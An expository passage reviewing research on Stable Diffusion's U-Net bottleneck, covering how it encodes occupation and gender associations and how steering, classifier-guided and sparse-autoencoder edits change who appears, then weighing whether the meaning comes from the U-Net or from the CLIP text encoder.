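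In this experiment, CLIP's text encoder supplies the prompt vectors that guide v1.5, and CLIP also labels the pictures. If CLIP associates classrooms with women, the generator might draw more female teachers, and CLIP might also label a teacher as a woman because of the classroom. The apparent agreement between the bottleneck and the pictures would then be partly circular.

The researchers labelled 1,800 generated pictures by hand, and CLIP's labels matched theirs 96% of the time. A 4% error rate can't explain the difference between 58% women among teachers and 2% among engineers, unless the errors are heavily concentrated in one occupation. This check doesn't show where the association between occupation and gender comes from, though. It may already be present in the text vectors, in which case the bottleneck passes it on.

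### Changing the wording

"Female pilot" specifies a gender, but it may also be an unusual phrase. Subtracting the distance for "male pilot" removes most of the effect of adding a word, but not an effect that occurs only when the model was trained on few images of female pilots and draws them badly. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* reports that image quality is higher when a prompt names the gender that the model already draws most often. Part of a high Δ could therefore reflect a difference in image quality.

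It is hard to tell how unusual a phrase was in training. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which examines how sampling settings affect the gender of lawyers in Stable Diffusion v2.1 images, points out that training captions and users' prompts are worded differently. This makes it hard to estimate how biased the training data are for a given prompt.

Zeng, Chen and Wong tried five other ways to specify gender and compared the resulting Δ values with those for "female" and "male". The table gives the Pearson correlations across occupations, where 1 means that the two sets of values lie exactly on a rising straight line:

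| Wording | v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" / "man" | 0.92 | at least 0.96 |
| "a doctor who is a woman" / "who is a man" | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| "she is a doctor" / "he is a doctor" | 0.84 | at least 0.96 |
| "Sarah, a doctor" / "John, a doctor" | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| "Ms." / "Mr." with a surname | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The v1.5 result evidently doesn't depend on the word "female". Names and titles agree less well in SDXL, and the researchers suggest that names also imply traits such as age and region, while titles are weaker cues for gender. All of these correlations are rough because they cover only ten occupations, and a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.9 could plausibly produce the 0.72.

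The alternative wordings don't fully solve the problem of unusual prompts, because "a pilot who is a woman" still describes the same uncommon subject. A high correlation also doesn't show where zero should be, because adding the same amount to every Δ leaves the correlation unchanged.

### Hairstyles from "man" to "woman"

Adding "male" or "female" works for occupations, but many aspects of appearance have no such pair of prompts. To study these, the researchers had ChatGPT write descriptions of faces and compared each one with two fixed prompts, "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". The score is the distance to "woman" minus the distance to "man", so a positive score means closer to "man":

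| Description of a person's hair | Score |
|---|---|
| Bald head with a light sheen and a well-groomed beard | 0.201 |
| Slicked-back, gelled hair with a sharp undercut | 0.119 |
| Shoulder-length hair in loose waves, tucked behind the ears | −0.186 |
| Shoulder-length hair with soft curls and subtle highlights | −0.208 |

Descriptions closer to "woman" also produced more pictures that CLIP classified as women. The most extreme scores are over four times as large as the highest Δ for an occupation, but the two measurements use different comparisons, so this doesn't show that hair matters more than occupation. The top result is also unsurprising because it involves a beard. The undercut is a better example of an association that the description doesn't state.

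The researchers use the difference between the distances because a single distance can mislead. If one description happens to produce a black-and-white picture, its vector may be far from both "man" and "woman" for reasons that have nothing to do with gender. For more than two groups, they subtract the average distance to all of them:

d′ᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ − (1/n)·Σₖ dᵢₖ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from description i to group j, and n is the number of groups. Suppose one hairstyle is 0.50 from "African" and 0.60 from the groups on average, while another is 0.30 from "African" and 0.25 from the groups on average. The second has the smaller raw distance, but the first is more closely associated with "African" than with the other groups, so its normalised score is −0.10.

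In the published ranking for "African", the curly afro came closest, with a score of −0.231, followed by a buzz cut with a clean-shaven look (−0.190) and long dreadlocks (−0.187). Long, wavy hair that fades from dark brown to blonde was furthest away (0.269). The buzz cut may rank above dreadlocks because the model tends to draw a man with short hair for "African", in which case the ranking mixes ethnicity with gender.

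The choice of normalisation mostly affects the middle of a ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation as well gave a similar order. Comparing the vectors only along the main directions that separate the groups often changed the order, but the hairstyles at either end stayed much the same, so they are the most reliable part of these results.

### Square plates and queens

The same vectors also show how much composition can affect a comparison. The researchers recorded them for 24,700 captions of food pictures and automatically grouped similar vectors. Many clusters matched kinds of food, such as soup in pots, sandwiches and salads. But the items in one cluster had only square plates in common, and another cluster contained rectangular plates. When the researchers added the average vector of the square-plate cluster to the bottleneck for "a photo of food", the food appeared on a square plate.

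If two dishes can be neighbours because of the plate, two occupations can be neighbours because both involve a person behind a desk. *SCALEX* also notes that Asian and Western soups lie in different parts of a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the vectors. This is weaker evidence, because t-SNE preserves close neighbours better than longer distances.

The researchers tried a version of the word arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". They subtracted the bottleneck vector for "a portrait of a man" from the one for "a portrait of a woman" and added the difference while the model drew a king. The king became a queen, and the same vector turned a male farmer and a male scientist into women.

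Intervening on the bottleneck gives stronger evidence than measuring a distance. In these examples, changing the bottleneck could alter a figure's perceived gender while the figure still looked like a farmer or a scientist. But the evidence is a few pictures, with no success rate. Other researchers had already trained bottleneck directions specifically to change the balance of men and women.

### Three claims about occupation

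Saying that these results show a representation of "doctor" at v1.4's bottleneck could mean several things, and the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

The most modest claim is that the bottleneck distinguishes occupations, meaning that prompts for doctors and pilots produce different activations there. This is almost certainly true of v1.4, because the prompt enters the network six times before the bottleneck, and the bottleneck contains information about objects and their positions. A hospital and a cockpit would produce different activations even if the people in them were identical. However, none of these experiments trained a probe to identify the occupation, so they don't show how accurately a probe could do so.

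The results for v1.5 with the adapter support the claim that an occupation's vector lies nearer to the vector for one gender, at least on average over many pictures. The order of the occupations holds under several changes of wording and broadly matches the generated pictures. V1.4 probably behaves similarly, since it shares training with v1.5 and has an imbalance of its own, but none of these studies measured it. The contrast between teachers and pilots is much more certain than the exact position of an occupation such as doctor.

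Nothing here supports the strongest claim, that the model has a distinct variable for occupation, one that represents "doctor" apart from the white coat, the stethoscope and the hospital. A distance between whole vectors can't separate an occupation from the things that usually accompany it, and the model could draw convincing doctors using only those things.

The v1.4 audit gives some reason to doubt that every occupation has such a variable. Luccioni and colleagues also used a question-answering model to choose the word that best described each person's appearance. The model named the occupation for 70% of the doctors, but for under 5% of the teachers, under 1% of the lawyers and none of the engineers. It might have named more occupations if the question had been about jobs. Still, a picture of a lawyer may show little more than a person in a suit, and Stable Diffusion can draw that without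 a separate bottleneck variable for "lawyer".

A better test would keep the surroundings fixed. Researchers could record the bottleneck for doctors, pharmacists and scientists who all wear white coats in the same plain room, and train a probe to tell them apart. They could then add the probe's "doctor" direction to a picture of someone on a beach. If the person only gained a white coat, the direction would represent the coat. If the model instead added something suited to a doctor on a beach, such as a first-aid bag, a separate variable for occupation would be much more plausible.

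## Does changing the bottleneck change who appears in the image?

The edits that turned a king into a queen and a male farmer into a woman were only a few examples. Other researchers changed the bottleneck while Stable Diffusion generated thousands of pictures of doctors, nurses and other workers, then counted the men and women in them. Most wanted the model to generate a more even mix of people, but their counts also test whether the bottleneck affects perceived gender.

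Measurements alone can't show whether the bottleneck affects who appears in the image, because the starting noise and the prompt influence both the bottleneck and the image. An intervention changes only the bottleneck and keeps the noise and prompt fixed, so any change in who appears must come from the bottleneck.

### Learning a vector for a missing word

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, worked on v1.4 itself. They add one vector c, with 1,280×8×8 numbers, to the output of the middle block at every step. To find a vector for "female", they proceed as follows:

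1. The model generates pictures from a prompt that names the attribute, such as "a female person".
2. The software takes one of these pictures and adds a known amount of noise ε to its latent, which gives xₜ⁺.
3. The U-Net predicts the noise, but with the prompt "a person" and with c added at the bottleneck.
4. The software adjusts c to reduce the error and leaves the model's weights alone.

The loss is the average over many pictures and noise levels of

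‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ⁺, t, "a person", c)‖²

The network's implied guess at the clean picture shows why c comes to stand for "female". Without c, the best guess for "a person" is a mixture:

x̂₀ = q·x̂_woman + (1 − q)·x̂_man

Here q is the probability, given the noisy latent, that the picture shows a woman. The other two terms are the best guesses for a woman and for a man. Every training picture shows a woman, so the guess is off by

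(1 − q)·(x̂_woman − x̂_man)

and c can lower the loss by supplying that difference. Once the latent is clear enough to show a woman, q is close to 1 and c has little left to correct. The vector therefore learns mainly from noise levels at which the figure's gender is still open.

Nothing in the loss restricts c to gender. If the pictures for "a female person" also show younger people or tighter framing than those for "a person", c will encode those differences too. When Li and colleagues trained vectors on celebrity photographs instead of generated pictures, the vectors also encoded the centred position of the faces and changed the pictures more than intended.

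For the main experiment they used "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a person", with 1,000 pictures and 10,000 training steps, and trained a second vector for men in the same way. They then tested both on 36 occupations that had played no part in the training. For each picture, the software added the male or the female vector with equal probability, and CLIP labelled the result. The score is the deviation ratio, which for two genders is

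2·|p − 0.5|

where p is the share of women. An even split gives 0, and pictures of only one gender give 1.

| Occupation | Unedited v1.4 | With the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| CEO | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Mechanic | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Secretary | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Nurse | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Receptionist | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Hairdresser | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average of all 36 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

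A ratio of 0.92 means that 96% of the doctors had the same perceived gender, and the published examples are mostly men. With the vectors, the split was even. This is clear causal evidence from v1.4, based on 150 pictures per occupation.

The results for receptionists show the limits of the method. A ratio of 0.64 presumably means that 82% of the images showed women. If the female vector always produced a woman, the male vector produced a man only about 36% of the time. That is well above the 8% of men among the unedited receptionists, but most receptionists generated with the male vector were still women. By the same calculation, the male vector produced a man 38% of the time for nurses.

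An unbalanced starting ratio can't fully explain this, because mechanics started at 1.00 and ended near balance. Seven occupations kept a ratio above 0.3, and five of them (hairdresser, housekeeper, nurse, receptionist and secretary) are stereotypically female, so the male vector may have been too weak. Li and colleagues used both vectors at their learned strength.

They also added "successful" to every prompt, since this word tends to produce images of men. With the bottleneck vectors, the average ratio rose from 0.17 to 0.23. With Unified Concept Editing, an earlier method that changes the model's weights one profession at a time, it rose from 0.22 to 0.52, so the bottleneck vectors evidently depend less on the exact words of the prompt. Vectors for three racial groups lowered the average ratio from 0.56 to 0.23.

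There is less evidence on whether the edits damage the pictures. With the gender vectors, the CLIP score for how well a picture matches its prompt hardly changed, from 27.51 to 27.33, but a badly drawn face would not show up in this score. Li and colleagues also report FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. It rose from 14.09 to 15.98, a modest loss, but these figures come from a comparison of safety methods, so they probably describe the vectors against sexual and violent content. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to change one attribute precisely with a linear vector. In some examples, they averaged each edited latent with the latent from an unedited run to keep more of the original picture.

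### Steering a whole batch

Li and colleagues assign each picture a gender in advance, so some pictures have to change a lot. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) instead sets a target for a whole batch and leaves open which pictures change. They tested this on v1.5 and P2, a diffusion model that generates only faces.

Their method starts with a linear classifier that predicts perceived gender from the bottleneck at each step. For v1.5, they trained it on 10,000 pictures generated from "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", with the prompts as labels. During generation, the classifier gives every picture i in a batch of N a probability pᵢ of showing a woman. The average of these,

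p̂ = (1/N)·Σ pᵢ

estimates the share of women in the batch. A loss L measures how far p̂ is from the target, say one half, and the software changes every picture's bottleneck activation by

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ − γ·∂L/∂hᵢ

where γ is the strength of the correction. The changed activations then go into the enlarging half of the U-Net.

With two classes, the derivative shows which pictures move most. If w is the direction that the classifier uses to tell women from men at that step, then

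∂L/∂hᵢ = (∂L/∂p̂)·(1/N)·pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)·w

The factor pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 when the classifier assigns each gender a probability of 50% and about 0.01 when it assigns one gender 99%. The push is therefore about 25 times as strong for a doctor whose gender looks ambiguous as for one who already looks clearly male.

An experiment on the face model shows why this helps. Parihar and colleagues sorted female faces into four groups by their distance from a gender classifier's boundary and pushed them all towards "male". Faces near the boundary changed cleanly, but those far from it came out distorted. Some facial features form before the classifier becomes reliable, so a late push conflicts with them.

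The fairness discrepancy (FD) measures balance as the distance between the average classifier output and an even distribution. For two genders it equals √2·|p − 0.5|, where p is the classifier's average probability for one of them. In v1.5, FD fell from 0.355 to 0.015 for "a photo of a doctor" and from 0.235 to 0.093 for "a photo of a firefighter". If we read the classifier's probabilities as counts, the gender split went from about 75:25 to 51:49 for doctors and from about 67:33 to 57:43 for firefighters.

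FID also improved, from 70.11 to 67.36 for doctors, but this is weak evidence that the edit doesn't harm image quality. Parihar and colleagues compute FID against a reference set with equal numbers of each group, so a better gender balance can lower the score even if individual faces get slightly worse. When they tested different edit strengths, a larger γ gave better balance but worse image quality.

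This method connects the two kinds of evidence more directly than the learned vectors do, because the direction w comes from a classifier that only reads the bottleneck, and moving the bottleneck along it changed who appeared. But a classifier trained on celebrity photographs did not effectively guide v1.5's own pictures, so a direction that separates men from women in one set of pictures may not steer another.

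### Strengthening features that are already active

A learned vector or a classifier direction changes many aspects of the activation at once. To change fewer, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced DiffLens in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It uses an SAE to split the bottleneck activation into features and edits only those related to the chosen attribute. They tested it on P2 and "Stable Diffusion" but didn't give the latter's version number, so the results can't count as evidence about v1.4 specifically.

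For Stable Diffusion, the SAE has 5,120 features and works on the middle block's activations from all steps. It was trained on 100,000 pictures from prompts that named an occupation together with a gender, age group or race. It therefore probably learned features for these attributes more easily than Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs, which learned from general web captions.

To choose the features, Shi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the bottleneck, much like the one in *Balancing Act*, and asked how much each feature contributes to its output. Let sᵢ be the coefficient of feature i, sᵢ′ a baseline value such as zero, and F the classifier's probability for a class such as "female". The attribution score is

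Sᵢ = (sᵢ − sᵢ′)·∫₀¹ ∂F/∂sᵢ dα

where the derivative is taken at points on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the actual coefficients (α = 1). For a linear classifier with direction w, the score is proportional to

(sᵢ − sᵢ′)·(w·fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the feature's dictionary vector. A feature ranks high if it is strongly active and its vector points the same way as w. They add up the scores over 1,000 pictures and all steps and keep the highest-ranking features, 30 in their main test on the face model.

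Shi and colleagues describe this as finding the mechanism that generates the bias, but the ranking is still correlational. It measures what moves their classifier, which isn't part of the image model. The causal test comes afterwards, when they multiply the chosen coefficients by β during generation:

h′ = h + (β − 1)·Σ sᵢ·fᵢ

For gender, β is only 1.4 to 1.5, so the edit strengthens existing features by about half. Other attributes needed a larger β, 3 for "old" and 5 for "Black". The layout edits on v1.4 used a far larger multiplier of 4,000.

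An edit of this kind has to take the prompt into account, and Shi and colleagues give doctors and receptionists as their example. Suppose 10% of the doctors are women, and strengthening the female features always turns a man into a woman. If q is the original share of women and r the share of pictures that get the edit, the new share is

q + r·(1 − q)

To reach one half, r has to be 0.44. If 90% of the receptionists are women, the same edit raises the share of women to 94%. To reach one half for receptionists, the edit has to strengthen male features instead, again in 44% of the pictures. Li and colleagues' method, which chooses between two vectors with equal probability, would avoid this problem if each vector could override the prompt, but the male vector usually couldn't for receptionists. Parihar and colleagues' method corrects each batch in whichever direction is necessary.

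Shi and colleagues compared these methods on Stable Diffusion with 500 pictures each of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The last column gives CLIP's similarity between each original picture and its edited version:

| Method | FD, gender | FD, age | FD, race | FID, gender edit | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.06 | – |
| Kwon and colleagues | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 166.11 | 0.825 |
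| Parihar and colleagues | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 151.68 | 0.848 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129.37 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuning the model | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.47 | 0.878 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.83 | 0.850 |

The FD for gender corresponds to a split of about 90:10 without editing and about 53:47 with DiffLens. All four bottleneck methods improved the gender balance to some degree. This shared improvement matters more here than the methods' ranking, because Shi and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and may have tuned their own method best.

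The result for Li and colleagues' vectors agrees well with their own data. Dividing a deviation ratio by √2 gives the FD, so their ratios for doctors, nurses and receptionists correspond to FDs of 0.00, 0.44 and 0.45. These average 0.30, and the new test, which adds firefighters, gives 0.305. The vectors' weakness on stereotypically female jobs is probably real.

The figures for Parihar and colleagues' method look worse than in their own paper, and its FID rose from 120 to 152. The two FID results aren't comparable because the reference set here uses real portraits instead of a matched, balanced set. DiffLens did poorly on race, where Li and colleagues' vectors worked much better. Shi and colleagues say that some racial features are hard to identify and that strong edits reduce image quality.

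In their tests on the face model, the result depended on which SAE features they strengthened. Strengthening the features with the highest attribution scores lowered FD for gender from 0.226 to 0.002, while strengthening the most active features raised it to 0.303. Applying attribution to the original activations, without an SAE, lowered FD to 0.072 but visibly distorted the pictures.

In portraits, some individual features for perceived gender seem to control short hair or a moustache. One turns the head to the side and counts towards both gender and age. At least in these pictures, perceived gender looks more like a set of visible traits than a single property.

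### A correction before the U-Net

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present another method with a similar name and tools, SAE Debias, in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*. They tested it on v1.4, v1.5, v2.1 and SDXL. SAE Debias changes activations in the second-to-last layer of the CLIP text encoder, before the prompt reaches the U-Net, so it provides no evidence about the bottleneck.

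The SAE learned from 257,478 short biographies covering 28 professions. For each profession P, Wu and colleagues average the SAE coefficients separately for men and women and take the difference:

Δh_P = μ_male − μ_female

During generation, they decode this difference, multiply it by a small negative number and add it to the text encoder's activation for the job word. For a profession outside the 28, they use a weighted mixture of the known directions.

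The effect on v1.4 was very small. Across ten pictures for each of 83 professions, the average share of the more common gender fell from 85.18% to 83.49%. That is a difference of 14 pictures out of 830 and could easily be chance. A perfectly fair model would score about 62%, because ten pictures often split unevenly by chance. The formula may be part of the reason for the small effect. As written, it moves every profession away from "male", which should reduce the imbalance among doctors but worsen it among nurses.

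Even a larger effect would not show where the U-Net represents gender, because an edited text vector influences the bottleneck only in the way a different prompt would, and it also reaches the nine later cross-attention layers.

### A vector that works and a vector the model uses

Intervening on the U-Net's bottleneck affects its later layers in ways that change perceived gender, but this doesn't yet show that the unedited model relies on the same vectors when it generates an image of a doctor.

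Suppose perceived gender depended on the sum of two bottleneck numbers, h₁ + h₂, and that in ordinary runs only h₁ varied. Raising h₂ would turn men into women, yet h₂ would never be the reason that an unedited picture shows a woman. More generally, let G(h) be a score for how female the finished figure looks. A small edit changes it by

G(h + β·v) − G(h) ≈ β·∇G·v

so v has some effect whenever it isn't at right angles to the gradient ∇G. In a space of 81,920 dimensions, a great many vectors meet that condition. For the model to use v, the activations must also vary along v from one ordinary picture to the next, and that variation must affect who appears.

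The methods differ in how much they show about this. Li and colleagues train c only for its effect on the prediction, so c could resemble h₂ in the example. One of their safety experiments suggests that such vectors aren't unique. On prompts prone to sexual content, subtracting a vector for "sexual" lowered the share of inappropriate pictures from 37% to 30%, while a separately trained vector for "anti-sexual" lowered it to 22%. The two vectors may differ only in strength, or they may point along different lines, in which case neither is the only direction for sexual content.

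The evidence for Parihar and colleagues' direction is stronger, because the direction separates men from women in the model's unedited activations. However, the prompts for those pictures named a gender, unlike "a photo of a doctor", and the model could determine gender differently when the prompt doesn't specify it.

DiffLens comes closest to testing whether the model uses the bottleneck's features. Scaling leaves inactive features at zero, and all the values of β that Shi and colleagues report are 1 or higher, so their interventions can only strengthen features that are already active in the image. But a feature that matters at one and a half times its normal strength might make little difference at normal strength. Setting the gender features to zero, or fixing them at their average over many images of doctors, would show more. If v1.4 still drew almost only men, the features couldn't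 be necessary for the imbalance, and the skip connections or the later cross-attention layers would be enough to produce it.

Even a correction that works perfectly doesn't show where the imbalance comes from. Pushing the bottleneck towards "female" can cancel a bias towards male doctors that was already in the text encoder's vector for "doctor".

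## Does the meaning come from the image network or from the text encoder?

The text encoder may be the source of much more than a bias towards male doctors. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) argue in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* that Stable Diffusion's representation of what objects are comes from CLIP, and that the denoising process is only a "visual decoder" for it.

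The experiment gives good evidence that the typical properties of a noun are easiest to read from CLIP, but much less evidence about what differs between two pictures of the same thing.

### Predicting people's ratings of nouns

Braunstein and colleagues used an existing dataset in which people rated 1,000 nouns for common things, such as "bear", on 229 attributes. The attributes include "is it dangerous?" and "does it have corners?", and each rating is the median of at least three answers on a 1-to-5 scale. They gave each noun to Stable Diffusion as a one-word prompt and generated 50 pictures per noun, each from different starting noise. They recorded activations from the layers of CLIP's text encoder, and from the U-Net's bottleneck and output at each of 50 denoising steps.

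The paper doesn't name the version of Stable Diffusion. The text encoder it describes, ViT-L/14 with 12 blocks, is the one in v1.4 and v1.5, so the model was probably one of the v1 series. But the paper also says the model was trained on LAION-400M, which v1.4's model card doesn't mention. The results probably apply to v1.4, but the paper doesn't establish that they come from it.

The probe is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. After PCA has compressed an activation to a shorter vector x, the probe predicts the rating y for one attribute as

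ŷ = β·x + c

and training chooses β and c to minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α·‖β‖²

The penalty, whose strength is α, makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual nouns.

To test the probes on new nouns, the researchers divided the 1,000 nouns into five groups of 200. They trained each probe on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been the test group. They chose α and the number of principal components by cross-validation within the four training groups, so the test nouns did not influence these settings.

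A permutation test then checked whether each probe did better than chance. The researchers shuffled the human ratings among the nouns 2,500 times and counted how often the probe's predictions fitted the shuffled ratings better than the real ones:

p = (number of better fits + 1) / 2,501

A probe passed a test if p was below 0.05. The 229 attributes and five test groups give 1,145 tests, so about 57 would pass by chance. At the U-Net's final output, 99.74% passed, or all but three of the tests. Passing shows only that a probe found at least a little information about an attribute.

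### Where the error was lowest

Braunstein and colleagues compared the three places by the probes' root mean squared error, averaged over the attributes. The error was significantly lower at the final layer of CLIP than at the bottleneck or the output at any step.

The bottleneck came second, with a lower error than the output at every step. Its error stayed nearly constant throughout generation, while the output's rose during the early steps and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the bottleneck's error stays nearly constant because the cross-attention layers before it bring in the same CLIP vectors at each step.

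They also sorted the attributes into spatial ones, which concern an object's physical form or appearance, and non-spatial ones, such as "do you love it?". The non-spatial attributes had the lower error everywhere, which surprised the researchers because the model was trained to make pictures. But the error also depends on how much the ratings vary. A probe that always predicts the average rating has an error of only 0.56 if 98% of nouns are rated 1 and the rest 5, but 1.41 if the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5. The non-spatial attributes include "is it an insect?" and "is it a person?", which have the same rating for nearly every noun, so the lower non-spatial error may come partly from attributes like these.

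The result for size doesn't have this problem, because it compares the same attributes in different places. Questions such as "is it bigger than a car?" had a lower error than the average attribute at the bottleneck and in the later CLIP layers, but a higher error at the U-Net's output. Braunstein and colleagues suggest that a compact representation suits a property of the whole object. V1.4's bottleneck has more values than its output, so the explanation would have to be the bottleneck's coarse grid. The questions are also about an object's real-world size, which may not be clear from a close-up of a beetle or a distant view of a house.

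### Which attributes go together

Braunstein and colleagues also looked at pairs of attributes. They call two attributes entangled if their probes have significantly similar or significantly opposite weights β. For people, they apply the same test to the ratings. They then counted how often the probes and people disagreed:

| Activations | Only the probes entangle the pair | Only people entangle the pair | Probes and people agree |
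|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| Bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

The paper concludes that CLIP separates attributes best and that they become more entangled as the prompt turns into a picture. In this table, however, agreement with people rises from CLIP to the output, which makes the output a better choice than CLIP if the aim is to find the most human-like representation.

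Both trends may come mostly from the test itself. People's ratings are the same in every row, so the first two columns show that the probes entangled about 44 percentage points more pairs at the output than in CLIP. The probes had about 120 principal components for CLIP, 600 to 1,100 for the bottleneck and 1,550 to 1,950 for the output. Shuffled vectors with d entries have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√d, so two sets of weights count as significantly similar above roughly

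1.64 / √d

That is about 0.15 for CLIP, 0.06 for the bottleneck and 0.04 for the output. Two attributes whose weights have a similarity of 0.1 would therefore count as separate in CLIP but as entangled in both parts of the U-Net. Repeating the test with the same number of components for all three would show how much of the trend remains.

### One rating for every picture of a bear

Each noun has one set of ratings, so all 50 pictures of a bear have the same rating for "is it dangerous?", whether the bear is asleep or attacking. This favours CLIP in two ways.

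The U-Net receives information about the prompt's noun only through CLIP's vectors, so the bottleneck can't contain more information about the noun's ratings than those vectors do. At most, the U-Net could make the ratings easier to predict with a linear probe. The low error at CLIP's final layer means that CLIP already arranges nouns in a way that suits a linear probe, and that the U-Net doesn't improve on this arrangement.

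CLIP's vector for "bear" is also identical every time, while the bottleneck changes with the starting noise. Write the bottleneck activation for one picture as

x = m + n

where m is the average for the noun and n is what is particular to this picture. The probe's average squared error for the noun is then

(y − β·m − c)² + Var(β·n)

The last term is zero for CLIP. At the bottleneck it is positive unless the probe ignores every direction in which pictures of the same noun differ. The bottleneck could therefore have a higher error than CLIP even if its averages contained the same information. Braunstein and colleagues treated the 50 activations for each noun as separate examples. Averaging each noun's activations before training the probe would remove most of this disadvantage.

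For many questions about the bottleneck, n is the part of interest. Every picture generated from "a photo of a doctor" has the same prompt vectors, so a probe on CLIP must produce the same output for all of them. It can learn that most of the doctors look like men, but not which ones do. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that they would need ratings of the generated pictures to go beyond the prompts.

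The study also provides little evidence about people in general. At CLIP's final layer, the probes for "Is it a person?" and "Is it a specific gender?" failed the permutation test in at least one of the five groups. The researchers attribute this to the ratings, which are the same for nearly all the nouns. A probe therefore has few contrasting examples to learn from and can keep its error low by always predicting the most common rating, so the failures don't show that CLIP lacks information about gender.

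### 5,000 pictures from one prompt

Kvinge and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures with v1.4 for each of four prompts, including "a photograph of a beautiful lake", and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations for each prompt separately. This measured the variation among pictures from the same prompt, which counts as error in Braunstein and colleagues' design.

One of their two methods counts neighbours. If activations lie on a d-dimensional surface, doubling the radius of a small ball around one activation multiplies the number of other activations inside it by about 2ᵈ. The second method uses only the distances from each activation to its two nearest neighbours.

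All 5,000 pictures of a lake share the same CLIP vectors, so those vectors have a dimension of zero in this experiment. The estimated dimension of the finished latents ranged from 55 to 70 across the four prompts with one method and from 65 to 85 with the other. The bottleneck also varied within each prompt, by an amount that depended on the prompt, but there the two methods often ranked the prompts differently. The text therefore influences how the pictures vary, but the variation comes from the starting noise and how the U-Net processes it.

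To find out which prompts lead to more variation, they completed "A cute" with each of ten words, including "raccoon", "slug", "opilio" (a kind of crab) and the invented "gabordorifond". They used a separate language model to measure each prompt's perplexity, or how unexpected its wording is. Prompts with higher perplexity tended to have a higher dimension at the bottleneck, but perplexity had almost no relation to the dimension of the final latents.

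Kvinge and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar prompts produce noisier activations. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only ten prompts, and the probability a language model assigns is only a rough guide to how often a word appeared in Stable Diffusion's own training data. Whatever the explanation, the bottleneck varies in a way that depends on the prompt rather than simply reproducing a fixed code for the noun, and a single rating per noun can't capture this variation.

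### Meaning without a prompt

The U-Net seems to do more than decode CLIP's vectors, because image networks encode things people can interpret even without text. The face models had directions for smiles and age although they never received a prompt, and v1.4's bottleneck features predicted a rough layout even in the pass with the empty prompt.

*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) makes a more direct comparison with CLIP. The researchers used 4.7 million answers from people who had seen three pictures of objects and picked the odd one out. They added noise to the same pictures, ran them through Stable Diffusion v1.5 without text, and averaged each layer's activations over the grid. For each set of three, they paired the two pictures with the highest cosine similarity and counted the third as the model's odd one out.

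The best layer of v1.5 agreed with people 45.31% of the time. Guessing would give about 33%, and people disagree among themselves so often that no model could exceed about 67%. CLIP's text vectors for the objects' names gave 44.30%, so on this test the U-Net's activations without text were about as human-like as the text encoder's vectors. The best layer was in the upsampling half of the U-Net, but Linhardt and colleagues report that the bottleneck came close to it in v1.5. In v2.1, the bottleneck was clearly worse than the best layer.

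The comparison isn't entirely even, because the U-Net was given a photograph and CLIP only a name. An empty prompt also doesn't undo the U-Net's training on captioned pictures. The face models are better evidence that denoising alone can produce meaningful structure, but only for a narrow range of pictures. Together, the results make it likely that the U-Net has some semantic structure of its own.

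In v2.1, the text mattered most when noise hid most of the image. Naming the object in the prompt raised the bottleneck's agreement with people from 35.8% to 41.1% at a noise level of 90%, but only from 36.4% to 36.6% at 5%. If v1.4 behaves similarly, the prompt supplies most of the object's identity in the early steps, and later the U-Net can recognise the object from the latent.

### What the text encoder works out by itself

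Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, looked inside the text encoder by turning its intermediate layers into pictures. Normally the U-Net receives the output of the last layer after a final normalisation. They took the output hˡ of an earlier layer l, applied the same normalisation, and generated a picture from that:

I = Diff(norm(hˡ))

They did this for every fourth layer with four seeds, and people or GPT-4V answered questions about what the pictures showed. The models were Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DeepFloyd, whose text encoders differ from v1.4's, so the layer numbers don't carry over to v1.4.

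Single objects appeared at earlier layers than objects with a colour, and two coloured objects appeared latest. Early layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "A cake on a cloud", DeepFloyd first generated a cake decorated with a cloud, and showed the cake on the cloud only at the last layer. For celebrities, a general human form appeared first, and a recognisable face appeared only in the final layers.

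The text encoder thus works out part of a prompt's meaning before the U-Net starts, but its last layer doesn't always give the best result. For about 80% of the simple prompts that failed, an earlier layer had produced a correct picture.

These pictures can't show how much of the meaning comes from CLIP alone, because the U-Net draws all of them. If the vectors from an early CLIP layer produce a picture of a kangaroo, they are enough to specify the animal, but the U-Net's weights still supply what a kangaroo looks like. "Decoder" is a reasonable name for the U-Net's role, as long as the term includes everything the U-Net learned about how things look.

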